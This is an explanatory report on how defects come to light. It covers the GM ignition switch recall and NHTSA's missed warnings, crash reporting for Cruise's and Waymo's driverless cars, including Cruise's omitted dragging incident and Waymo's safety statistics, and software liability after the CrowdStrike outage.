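Makers must also send the repair bulletins they issue to dealers and report foreign recalls of similar vehicles.

The GM recall led the Transportation Secretary to ask for an audit of how NHTSA used this information. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes a system that collected a great deal of information but checked very little of it. A car can have more than 15,000 components, so manufacturers have plenty of discretion in choosing among the 24 headings. NHTSA staff told the auditors that an airbag part inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or electrical system, and that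 some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. Because manufacturers reported quarterly, information could be months old when NHTSA received it.

NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it for these reports. The director of its defects office told the auditors that the agency relied on the "honor system". One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA employees had asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014.

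### What GM knew

GM admitted the main facts about the switch in a statement attached to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015), as part of an agreement that deferred its prosecution. The key had to stay in the "Run" position while the car was moving. A spring and a small plunger inside the switch held it there, and GM's specification required a torque, or twisting force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move it to "Accessory". This is roughly what a 300-gram weight would exert hanging 5 centimetres from the centre of the lock. McSwain Engineering (2014) later measured 9.24 newton-centimetres on a 2005 switch, equivalent to about 190 grams at the same distance.

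When the key slipped out of the Run position, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power-assisted braking. The module that fires the airbags also lost power. The fault could therefore make a driver lose control and then keep the airbags from inflating in the crash.

The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the ignition switch's torque was too low. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell". He did not want to delay production or harm the switch's electrical performance, so he approved the switch anyway. GM put it in the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

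Customers, journalists and GM's own employees soon reported engines cutting out. The company opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later after finding no fix with "an acceptable business case". It also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In June 2005 two of its safety executives drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a driver's knee could turn it off. GM then told the press that it did not consider this a safety problem.

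Instead of recalling the cars, GM sent its dealers a bulletin recommending a small insert for the key. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Dealers who searched GM's bulletins for "stall", the word customers would naturally use, would therefore miss the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the insert between 2005 and 2014.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay, blamed much of it on ignorance. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he said the engineers who examined the problem in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory would disable the airbags, so they treated the problem as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the money. However, according to the statement of facts, certain GM employees had understood the connection between the switch and the airbags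 by 2001.

The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, rejected the explanation. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that GM had lost a court case in 1976 over whether a part that made cars stall was a safety defect. GM's later conduct supports the group's argument. In March 2010 the company recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault, and accepted that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The loose switch also disabled the power steering, and had several worse effects.

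In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a longer plunger, which made the switch much harder to turn. He kept the old part number, contrary to GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them. New cars gradually became safer, while those already on the road kept the old switch. Fortune (2014) reports that DeGiorgio told investigators he did not recall making the change or keeping the number. But the company's files recorded the change, and other engineers knew about it. A March 2007 note from an inquiry into a different fault mentioned that he had increased the torque.

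### Two decisions not to investigate

In October 2006 two teenagers died in Wisconsin when their 2005 Cobalt hit trees and its airbags did not open. A state trooper concluded in a February 2007 report that the ignition switch had probably slipped to Accessory and prevented the airbags from deploying. The trooper had found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while moving. An Indiana University team investigating the crash for NHTSA suggested the same cause in an April report, which cited GM's bulletin about the switch.

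GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June 2007. Two employees reviewed the file, and neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One of them, an airbag investigator, noticed that the car's data recorder showed the key in Accessory, but attributed the failure to the long delay between the first impact and the last.

That September another employee proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to open in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel thought the airbags had not opened because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The airbag investigator also argued that complaints were no more frequent than for similar cars.

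NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended, wanted to learn more quickly because people had died. The panel had also asked for someone to watch for new cases, but the employee who took this on left in 2008 and nobody replaced him. In early 2010 a colleague considered reviving the proposal after new complaints, but dropped the idea when the investigator found the complaint rate was falling.

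Comparing complaint rates was reasonable, but it was a poor way to find this fault. Airbags are designed to stay shut in some crashes, so complaints about them mix real failures with correct behaviour. This resembles the problem of spotting heart attacks caused by Vioxx among those that would have happened anyway. But many of the Cobalt crashes had a distinctive clue that the heart attacks lacked, which was a recorder showing that the key had moved. Anyone who sorted the crashes by key position would have needed only a few cases to become suspicious. (The Ion's recorder could not store data after losing power, so its crashes left no such trace.)

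The Cobalt also stood out much less in consumer complaints than in the manufacturer's reports of deaths and injuries. When NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked fifteenth for complaints, fourth for deaths and second for injuries. These rankings were apparently based on the number of incidents, so the car's popularity may explain part of its position.

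NHTSA also held itself to a higher standard of proof than the law required. Its lawyers told the auditors that, for a serious hazard, the agency could force a recall by proving either how often a part failed or why. But the head of the division that screened complaints expected his staff to establish both before they even proposed an investigation.

### How a lawsuit exposed the changed part

In March 2010 Brooke Melton, aged 29, died in Georgia when her 2005 Cobalt crashed with its key in the accessory position. Her family sued in *Melton v. General Motors*, alleging that a loss of power steering had caused the crash. Their lawyer hired an engineer, Mark Hood of McSwain Engineering, to examine the switch.

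By then GM had begun its own investigation of the airbags, after its lawyers noticed a pattern in the claims they were handling. In spring 2012, engineers visiting a salvage yard found that one Cobalt's key turned very easily, and they bought scales for weighing fish at a bait shop to measure the force. In May, investigators used better equipment and confirmed that the force was below the specification in most of the 2003 to 2007 cars they tested. Cars built after some point in 2006 met the specification. The investigators couldn't explain the difference, since the part number was the same. They asked DeGiorgio whether anything had changed, and he said nothing relevant had.

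Hood also collected switches from wrecked Cobalts, according to NSPE, an American society of professional engineers. He measured their torque, studied X-rays and took some apart. The plungers in the newer, stiffer switches were visibly different. His firm measured a torque of 17.57 newton-centimetres on a new replacement switch, almost twice the torque of the 2005 switch. Hood described his findings in a deposition, and the family's lawyer then questioned GM engineers under oath, who at first denied that anything had changed.

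GM's outside lawyers called the discovery a "bombshell", according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas presents it as the moment in 2013 when GM's staff understood that the part had changed. However, GM has admitted that some of its personnel knew by spring 2012 that the switch was a safety defect, and that it then concealed this from NHTSA. The company therefore already knew its cars were dangerous when the lawsuit solved the puzzle of the model years and put evidence of the change on record outside GM.

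GM still took another ten months to announce a recall. It notified NHTSA about the first group of cars on 7 February 2014, and by March the recall covered more than two million. By June 2015 it had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States over ignition switches that could slip out of position.

Estimates of the deaths differ widely. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have contributed to the front airbags not opening. Its victim compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries by 12 June 2015. That September, IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the totals at 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. The fund's decisions are a better guide than GM's count because someone examined each claim, but they leave out anyone who never filed one. They are also not court findings on each crash.

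GM agreed in September 2015 to forfeit $900 million, and the Justice Department required an independent monitor to review its recall process. Prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect and with wire fraud. Congress had set no criminal penalty for the underlying offence of missing the five-day reporting deadline.

### Why NHTSA missed the pattern

Between 2003 and the recall, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports on these cars and about 2,000 death and injury reports, roughly 90 of which involved at least one death. Drivers and others sent 9,266 complaints. Most of these reports and complaints had nothing to do with the switch, but some described the defect exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent the agency a copy of her letter to GM, in which she explained that the slightest touch on the ignition could shut off the car and called this "a safety/recall issue if there ever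 was one."

NHTSA's contractors and GM filed much of the evidence under the wrong headings. In September 2003 an Ion driver reported that a knee against the keys had stopped the engine three times, twice at 65 miles an hour. The contractors filed this under headlight switches. GM put one employee's report of the fault under "engine", another's under "electrical" and its bulletin under "steering". GM coded the fatal Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed parts, despite the trooper's report. A search under any one heading would have missed most of these records.

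The agency also had too few staff, and many lacked the right training. One employee first screened all complaints, about 330 a day by 2014, in roughly half his working hours. He had less than a minute for each and set about 90 percent aside. Three of the employees who assessed airbag incidents had no training in airbags. Those who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics, and nobody had worked out what the tests would show if there were no defects. From 2012, GM sent reports in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. The auditors found 13 reports from this period that may have concerned the switch, and staff had reviewed only one before the recall.

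The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concludes that NHTSA had enough information in 2007 to identify a potential defect. It blames poor information sharing and staff who had not kept up with airbag technology. HeraldNet's *House panel* adds that NHTSA's investigators did not know about GM's bulletin until after the recall, although the bulletin was in the agency's database and the Indiana report mentioned it.

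More data would not have solved this, because until spring 2012 nobody was both able to put the evidence together and obliged to do so. The Wisconsin trooper connected the switch to the airbags within four months, using one wrecked car and a website, but his job was only to explain that crash. NHTSA's staff were responsible for finding defects nationwide, but they did not understand how the airbags worked. GM had the engineers, the parts and the crash data. But its duty to notify NHTSA began only when it determined that a defect affected safety, which gave its managers a reason to postpone that decision. The Melton family's lawyer had the motive and the money to open up the switch, but only because a client's daughter had already died. By spring 2012, some of GM's staff knew that the switch was a safety defect, so the company had a duty to report it, but it concealed the defect for about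 20 months.

Both investigations have limits as evidence of how to divide the blame between NHTSA and GM. The auditors examined what NHTSA did with the information it had, but did not assess whether GM had disclosed everything. Valukas worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014) complained that his report overlooked GM's own early-warning reports, which the Center said revealed deaths from the switch as early as 2004.

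### Changes since 2014 and repair rates

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, which included checking manufacturers' reports, testing its statistical methods and recording why it declined to investigate. It began including its crash investigators in the meetings where it decides which defects to pursue. It also told staff to consider whether a fault in one system could disable another, the connection they had missed in 2007.

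In a February 2016 review of earlier recommendations, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. Congress offered the agency substantial extra money for 2016 to 2020 if the Transportation Department certified that the 17 reforms were complete.

In December 2015, Congress passed a law that raised the maximum fine for recall violations from $35 million to $105 million and extended the period for free repairs from ten to fifteen years. The law also allowed NHTSA to pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their information. This could help in a case like GM's, where several employees knew about the problem long before the regulator did.

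Even a prompt recall leaves many dangerous cars in use. Mashaw and Harfst put the overall repair rate at 75 percent in 2017, the same as the Transportation Department's 2015 figure for light vehicles. Manufacturers recalled some 147 million vehicles between 2011 and 2015, counting repeat recalls of the same car. If a quarter went unrepaired, owners missed about 37 million repairs. At the same rate, more than two million of GM's 8.7 million recalled cars would still have their original fault. Carmakers agreed in 2016 to aim for 100 percent, but recalls had become so common that regulators worried about owners ignoring them.

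## Crash reports from driverless cars: Cruise and Waymo

A driverless taxi is an AI system that makes its own decisions in traffic, and federal law lets companies release it under self-certification. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report these cars' crashes. The cars' cameras and sensors record most of what happens, so investigators don't have to reconstruct a crash from wreckage and old complaints, as they did with GM's ignition switch. But the company owns the recordings. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a driverless taxi firm owned by GM, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its report.

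### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) describes two legal ways to put a driverless car on the road. A company can install its driving software in a car that meets the federal safety standards, or use an exemption for a car that doesn't. The standards cover the vehicle, including its brakes and airbags, but don't include a driving test for the software.

The order requires companies that NHTSA names individually to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It covers both driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts as serious if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, or an airbag opens. Companies must report even unverified allegations, including those they learn of from the press.

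NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second amendment, in 2023, added a five-day report for some less serious crashes and changed the definition of "engaged", according to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The current definition includes failed attempts to switch the system on. The third amendment took effect in June 2025 and mostly narrowed the order:

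| | 2021 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days, update if there is important new information |
| Other driverless crash | Report by the 15th of the next month if there was any damage or injury | Same deadline, but usually only if damage exceeds $1,000 |
| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No report |
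| Crash involving several reporting companies | Each one reports | Usually only one reports |

The $1,000 limit doesn't apply if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, so it mainly excludes minor crashes in which another driver hit the driverless car. According to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies that fail to report properly risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The order runs for three years, until April 2028.

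In May 2026 NHTSA rejected requests to widen its crash-reporting order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reporting near misses would add to companies' work and that independent verification would delay reports. It also says that the order is an early-warning system and was never meant to compare companies, which is why NHTSA does not ask for mileage. NHTSA expected about 5,400 reportable driverless crashes a year and planned to make the order a permanent regulation.

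NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that the published data include no measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Companies also differ in how much their cars record and send back, so a company with better equipment can look worse because it learns of more crashes. This matters most for driver assistance in privately owned cars, where the maker may not hear of a crash unless the owner calls.

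### California's permits

California requires prior approval as well. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues separate permits for carrying passengers. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let Cruise charge for driverless rides, but only on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

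Officials can expand such a permit as evidence accumulates, or withdraw it. The DMV can suspend one immediately if it sees an unreasonable risk to the public. Permit holders must also report their driverless mileage to the CPUC every quarter, and by spring 2024 the quarterly total exceeded two million miles. California therefore has a measure of exposure, miles driven, that NHTSA lacks.

### What Cruise left out

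At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. The software had tracked the woman correctly before the collision but then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise published these findings in January 2024, along with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

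More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. That morning, staff described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They also tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, then filed a written report that left the dragging out, although the form called for a description of events before and after the crash. A second report, on 11 October, also left it out, and Cruise did not correct the omission until 3 November.

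State officials learned even less at first. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed the department a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned what happened next from another agency, which its spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. The DMV asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. A Cruise employee had told the CPUC by telephone that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman. According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the commission learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video existed, and received it eight days later.

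The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, Newsday reports.

The fines cost Cruise far less than losing its permits, which forced it to stop its driverless service in California. The CPUC imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, and Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The total, about $2.1 million, was roughly a quarter of the $8 million settlement the victim received, according to SFist (2024). GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

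### How far to trust a company's own reports

The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections disrupted this in three meetings. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

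That might explain the meetings but not the written reports, since Cruise didn't need an internet connection to describe in writing what the car did. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission deserves more weight than the Quinn Emanuel review, which Cruise paid for.

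Still, Cruise could not have hidden the crash itself, because the victim and the emergency services knew about it. NHTSA checks company reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, which should expose most missing crashes that hurt someone. What the software did is much harder to check, because the best evidence is in the company's recordings. Cruise's reports accurately described the part that bystanders could easily confirm and that made the human driver look responsible, but left out the part that exposed a fault in its own system.

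Cruise then reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Because Cruise did the review itself, the review is weak evidence that the remaining reports were complete. The public is even less able to check the reports, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep written crash descriptions confidential.

Regulators exposed the truth more by getting access to the video and talking to each other than through the reporting form. All three agencies had the full video in less than three weeks. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also required regular reports of mileage by zip code, software updates and known traffic violations. With these reports, NHTSA could compare Cruise's problems with how much its cars drove and see when the software changed. NHTSA obtained the reports only after finding that Cruise had omitted information, and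 it does not routinely require them from other companies.

### Waymo's freeway bar and recalls

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a section of Highway 101 near San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread on social media.

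On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited the cars' repeated entry into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was its second freeway halt of the year.

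NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not trigger a report. A regulator relying only on crash reports would have had to wait until a car hit a worker or a barrier. The DMV acted six days after the construction-zone incident because its power over permits did not depend on a collision, though it still needed to learn about the near misses.

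The same gap had appeared a year earlier with school buses. Using footage from cameras on its buses, Austin's school district counted 19 times in one autumn that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus, including some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

Some cars in ordinary recalls never get repaired. Waymo avoids this problem with software recalls because it controls its fleet and can update every car, but it first has to find a fix that works. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that one of two Waymo recalls had no fix yet (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

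### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main evidence of safety is a comparison covering more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026).

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, an earlier version by Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, describes the method. They divided the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA by the company's own mileage. For human drivers, they used police crash records and official traffic estimates from the same areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's passenger service did not yet use them. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They also counted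 vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counted twice in the human figures.

The last adjustment is for under-reporting. Waymo has to report nearly every injury crash, but human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Kusano and colleagues raised the human rate to make up for this. If the 82 percent figure rests on the same correction, removing it entirely would leave a reduction of about 74 percent:

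$$1 - \frac{0.18}{0.68} \approx 0.74.$$

The difference would therefore remain even if this estimate were far off. The 2025 amendment introduced a smaller problem in the other direction. If another driver lightly hits a Waymo and a passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, Waymo may no longer have to report the crash.

Insurance claims offer a partial check on Waymo's crash reports, because an injured person can file a claim regardless of what Waymo tells NHTSA. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. It found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims for the driverless cars. The injury result is based on only two claims, and the study is not fully independent, because Waymo staff wrote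 it with the insurer Swiss Re.

Outside researchers are more cautious. In *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Missy Cummings found that Waymo's and Cruise's cars in California had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Much of the disagreement comes from which crashes each side counts. Driverless companies had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so counting all crashes makes the companies look worse. Comparing injury crashes is fairer. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that the injury figures look promising but has long argued that they can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

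How safe Waymo looks also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for estimating what happens if Waymo replaces typical traffic, but beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive taxi driver.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

Deaths are so rare that a much longer record is necessary. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile was *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Treating each mile as a trial gives

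$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

This calculation uses the rule of three to find the number of trials instead of the rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone.

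Waymo has now driven roughly the required distance by carrying passengers, and at least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault.

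With two deaths in 270 million miles, the 95% upper limit is about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate used in the calculation. Human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance at that rate, and the difference between two and three could easily be chance. Counting only deaths that Waymo caused might reduce its total to zero and the limit to 1.1, but the human rate should then also count only deaths that the driver caused, which would lower it too. The national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

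Injuries were about seventy times as common as deaths in the figures Kalra and Paddock used, so 270 million miles provide a great deal of evidence about injuries. Together with the insurance claims, these miles strongly suggest that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on the same city streets, but they do not yet establish that the cars kill fewer.

Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles. If only the current version's miles counted, and it had driven 20 million without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Counting only those miles is too strict, but Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after an update, so a change intended to make them safer needs its own evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check each version, since companies can ask NHTSA to keep the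 version in a crash report confidential and don't have to tell the agency how many miles that version has driven.

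## Software liability: the CrowdStrike outage and lawsuits over chatbots

NHTSA could demand reports about Waymo's software because that software drives a car. Most other software has no such regulator, and the people it harms have seldom won much in court. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the company published a detailed technical explanation within three weeks. Families who blame chatbots for a relative's death have found it much harder to learn what the chatbots' makers knew.

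### Why software makers have seldom paid for harm

Most software comes with a licence in which the maker disclaims responsibility for faults or limits what it will pay. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software*, a bug in a bidding program led a construction company to bid $1.95 million too little for a hospital project. The licence limited damages to the price of the software, and Washington State's supreme court upheld that limit in 2000. The lawsuit revealed an internal memo showing that Timberline had known about the bug for months before the bid, but it gave other software makers little reason to fear similar suits.

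Someone without a contract can sue in tort, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. But under the economic loss rule, a victim who has lost only money usually can't recover it in tort. A patient can sue if a faulty program makes a hospital pump give an overdose, but if the same fault closes a warehouse for a week, the owner normally has only the contract to rely on. Software failures mostly waste time and money, so the rule excludes a large share of the harm they cause.

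Product liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. Courts developed this law for physical goods, and software may not count as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that few courts had ruled on the question, and that most of those had apparently decided software was not a product unless it was part of a physical one.

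A plaintiff whose claim survives all this must still prove that the fault caused the harm. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that an AI system helped the thief. A final judgment can take years or decades, and the vast majority of viable tort claims settle first. In the Melton case, an engineer took GM's switches apart and found the changed plunger, but many software cases end before anyone examines the code that closely.

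### What CrowdStrike explained without a court order

CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for signs of hacking. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon new detection rules without issuing a new version of the program. On 19 July 2024 it sent two rules meant to catch hackers misusing a channel that programs use to exchange data. It withdrew the rules 78 minutes later, but many computers were already crashing every time they restarted, and staff often had to repair the machines one by one.

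Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

In its root-cause analysis of 6 August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a new type of rule with 21 fields. Falcon could compare each field with a value from the computer, but the code supplied only 20 values. This had caused no problems in testing or in the rules released since March, because they all accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon didn't need to read one. One of the July rules required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which took it past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker let the rule through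 because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

The clean record before July was therefore no evidence that the new rule was safe. The rule of three applies only when trials resemble real use, and no earlier trial had used the 21st field. Releasing the rules to a few computers first would probably have caught the error, but CrowdStrike did this only for new versions of the program. Afterwards, it promised to release rules gradually too, added a check that stops Falcon reading past the end of the list, and hired two outside firms to review its code and testing.

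Cruise's false reports are a reason to be wary of a company's account of its own failure, but outsiders could check CrowdStrike's. The faulty file was on millions of other people's computers, and Microsoft's analysis of crash records confirmed that Falcon had read memory it should not have. CrowdStrike also had a commercial reason to explain itself quickly, since its customers could switch to another security company.

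### What Delta's lawsuit has added

Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. It put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta accused the company of skipping even minimal testing and installing the update without permission. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help.

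CrowdStrike argued that Georgia law barred Delta from recovering economic losses through tort claims. In the main ruling so far, on 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta had alleged that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge's view that this allegation was enough to state a claim. It also quotes CrowdStrike's president admitting that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

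At that stage, the judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike had been negligent. But the company's analysis makes the claim about one computer plausible, because the crash didn't depend on anything unusual about a customer's machine.

Reuters reported that Delta could pursue "much" of its case, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* described the result as a defeat for the airline. Delta had dropped its product liability claim. The judge narrowed its fraud claim but allowed a claim for computer trespass, which means interfering with someone's computer without authority.

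How much Delta recovers may depend more on its contract with CrowdStrike than on how many of its claims survive. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability below $10 million, according to Fortune (2024), or about 2 percent of the $500 million Delta wanted. A lawyer quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said most security companies' contracts exclude or limit such damages. Courts often refuse to enforce these limits if the company was grossly negligent, so Delta may have to prove gross negligence to recover a large sum.

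Other proceedings have added little about why the update failed. A federal court in Texas dismissed a class action by airline passengers in June 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. But in January 2026 a judge let passengers suing Delta itself revive some of their claims, according to Caulder (2026) in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer told a court third parties had already fully compensated the airline. Private payments can make up for a loss without the public learning its cause. The US government closed its own investigation of Delta's disruption in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

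Nearly everything the public knows about how the code failed therefore came from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and outside engineers. CrowdStrike's analysis identifies the missing safeguards but doesn't explain why its managers allowed rules to go to every customer at once. The Delta case could still reveal why, and whether employees had warned the managers. A trial could also establish how much of Delta's loss was the airline's own fault.

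### Compulsory reports of breaches and security flaws

A company has less reason to explain a failure that customers can't see, such as the theft of their data. A California law that took effect in 2003 required organizations to tell residents when an intruder had probably obtained their unencrypted personal data. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint warned about 35,000 Californians that criminals had bought their records by posing as legitimate businesses. After protests in other states, it notified about 110,000 more people, most of whom it had no legal duty to tell. By 2018 every American state had a notification law.

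States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used this variation to compare changes in identity theft between states with and without a law from 2002 to 2009, based on reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. They found that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

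That effect is modest, and the estimate is uncertain because many victims never report the crime or find out how the thief got their details. The laws did much more to inform the public, by exposing breaches that companies could otherwise have kept quiet. But people usually learn from a notice what the intruder took, and little about the security failure that let the intruder in. The CrowdStrike outage would not have triggered these laws, since nobody stole personal data.

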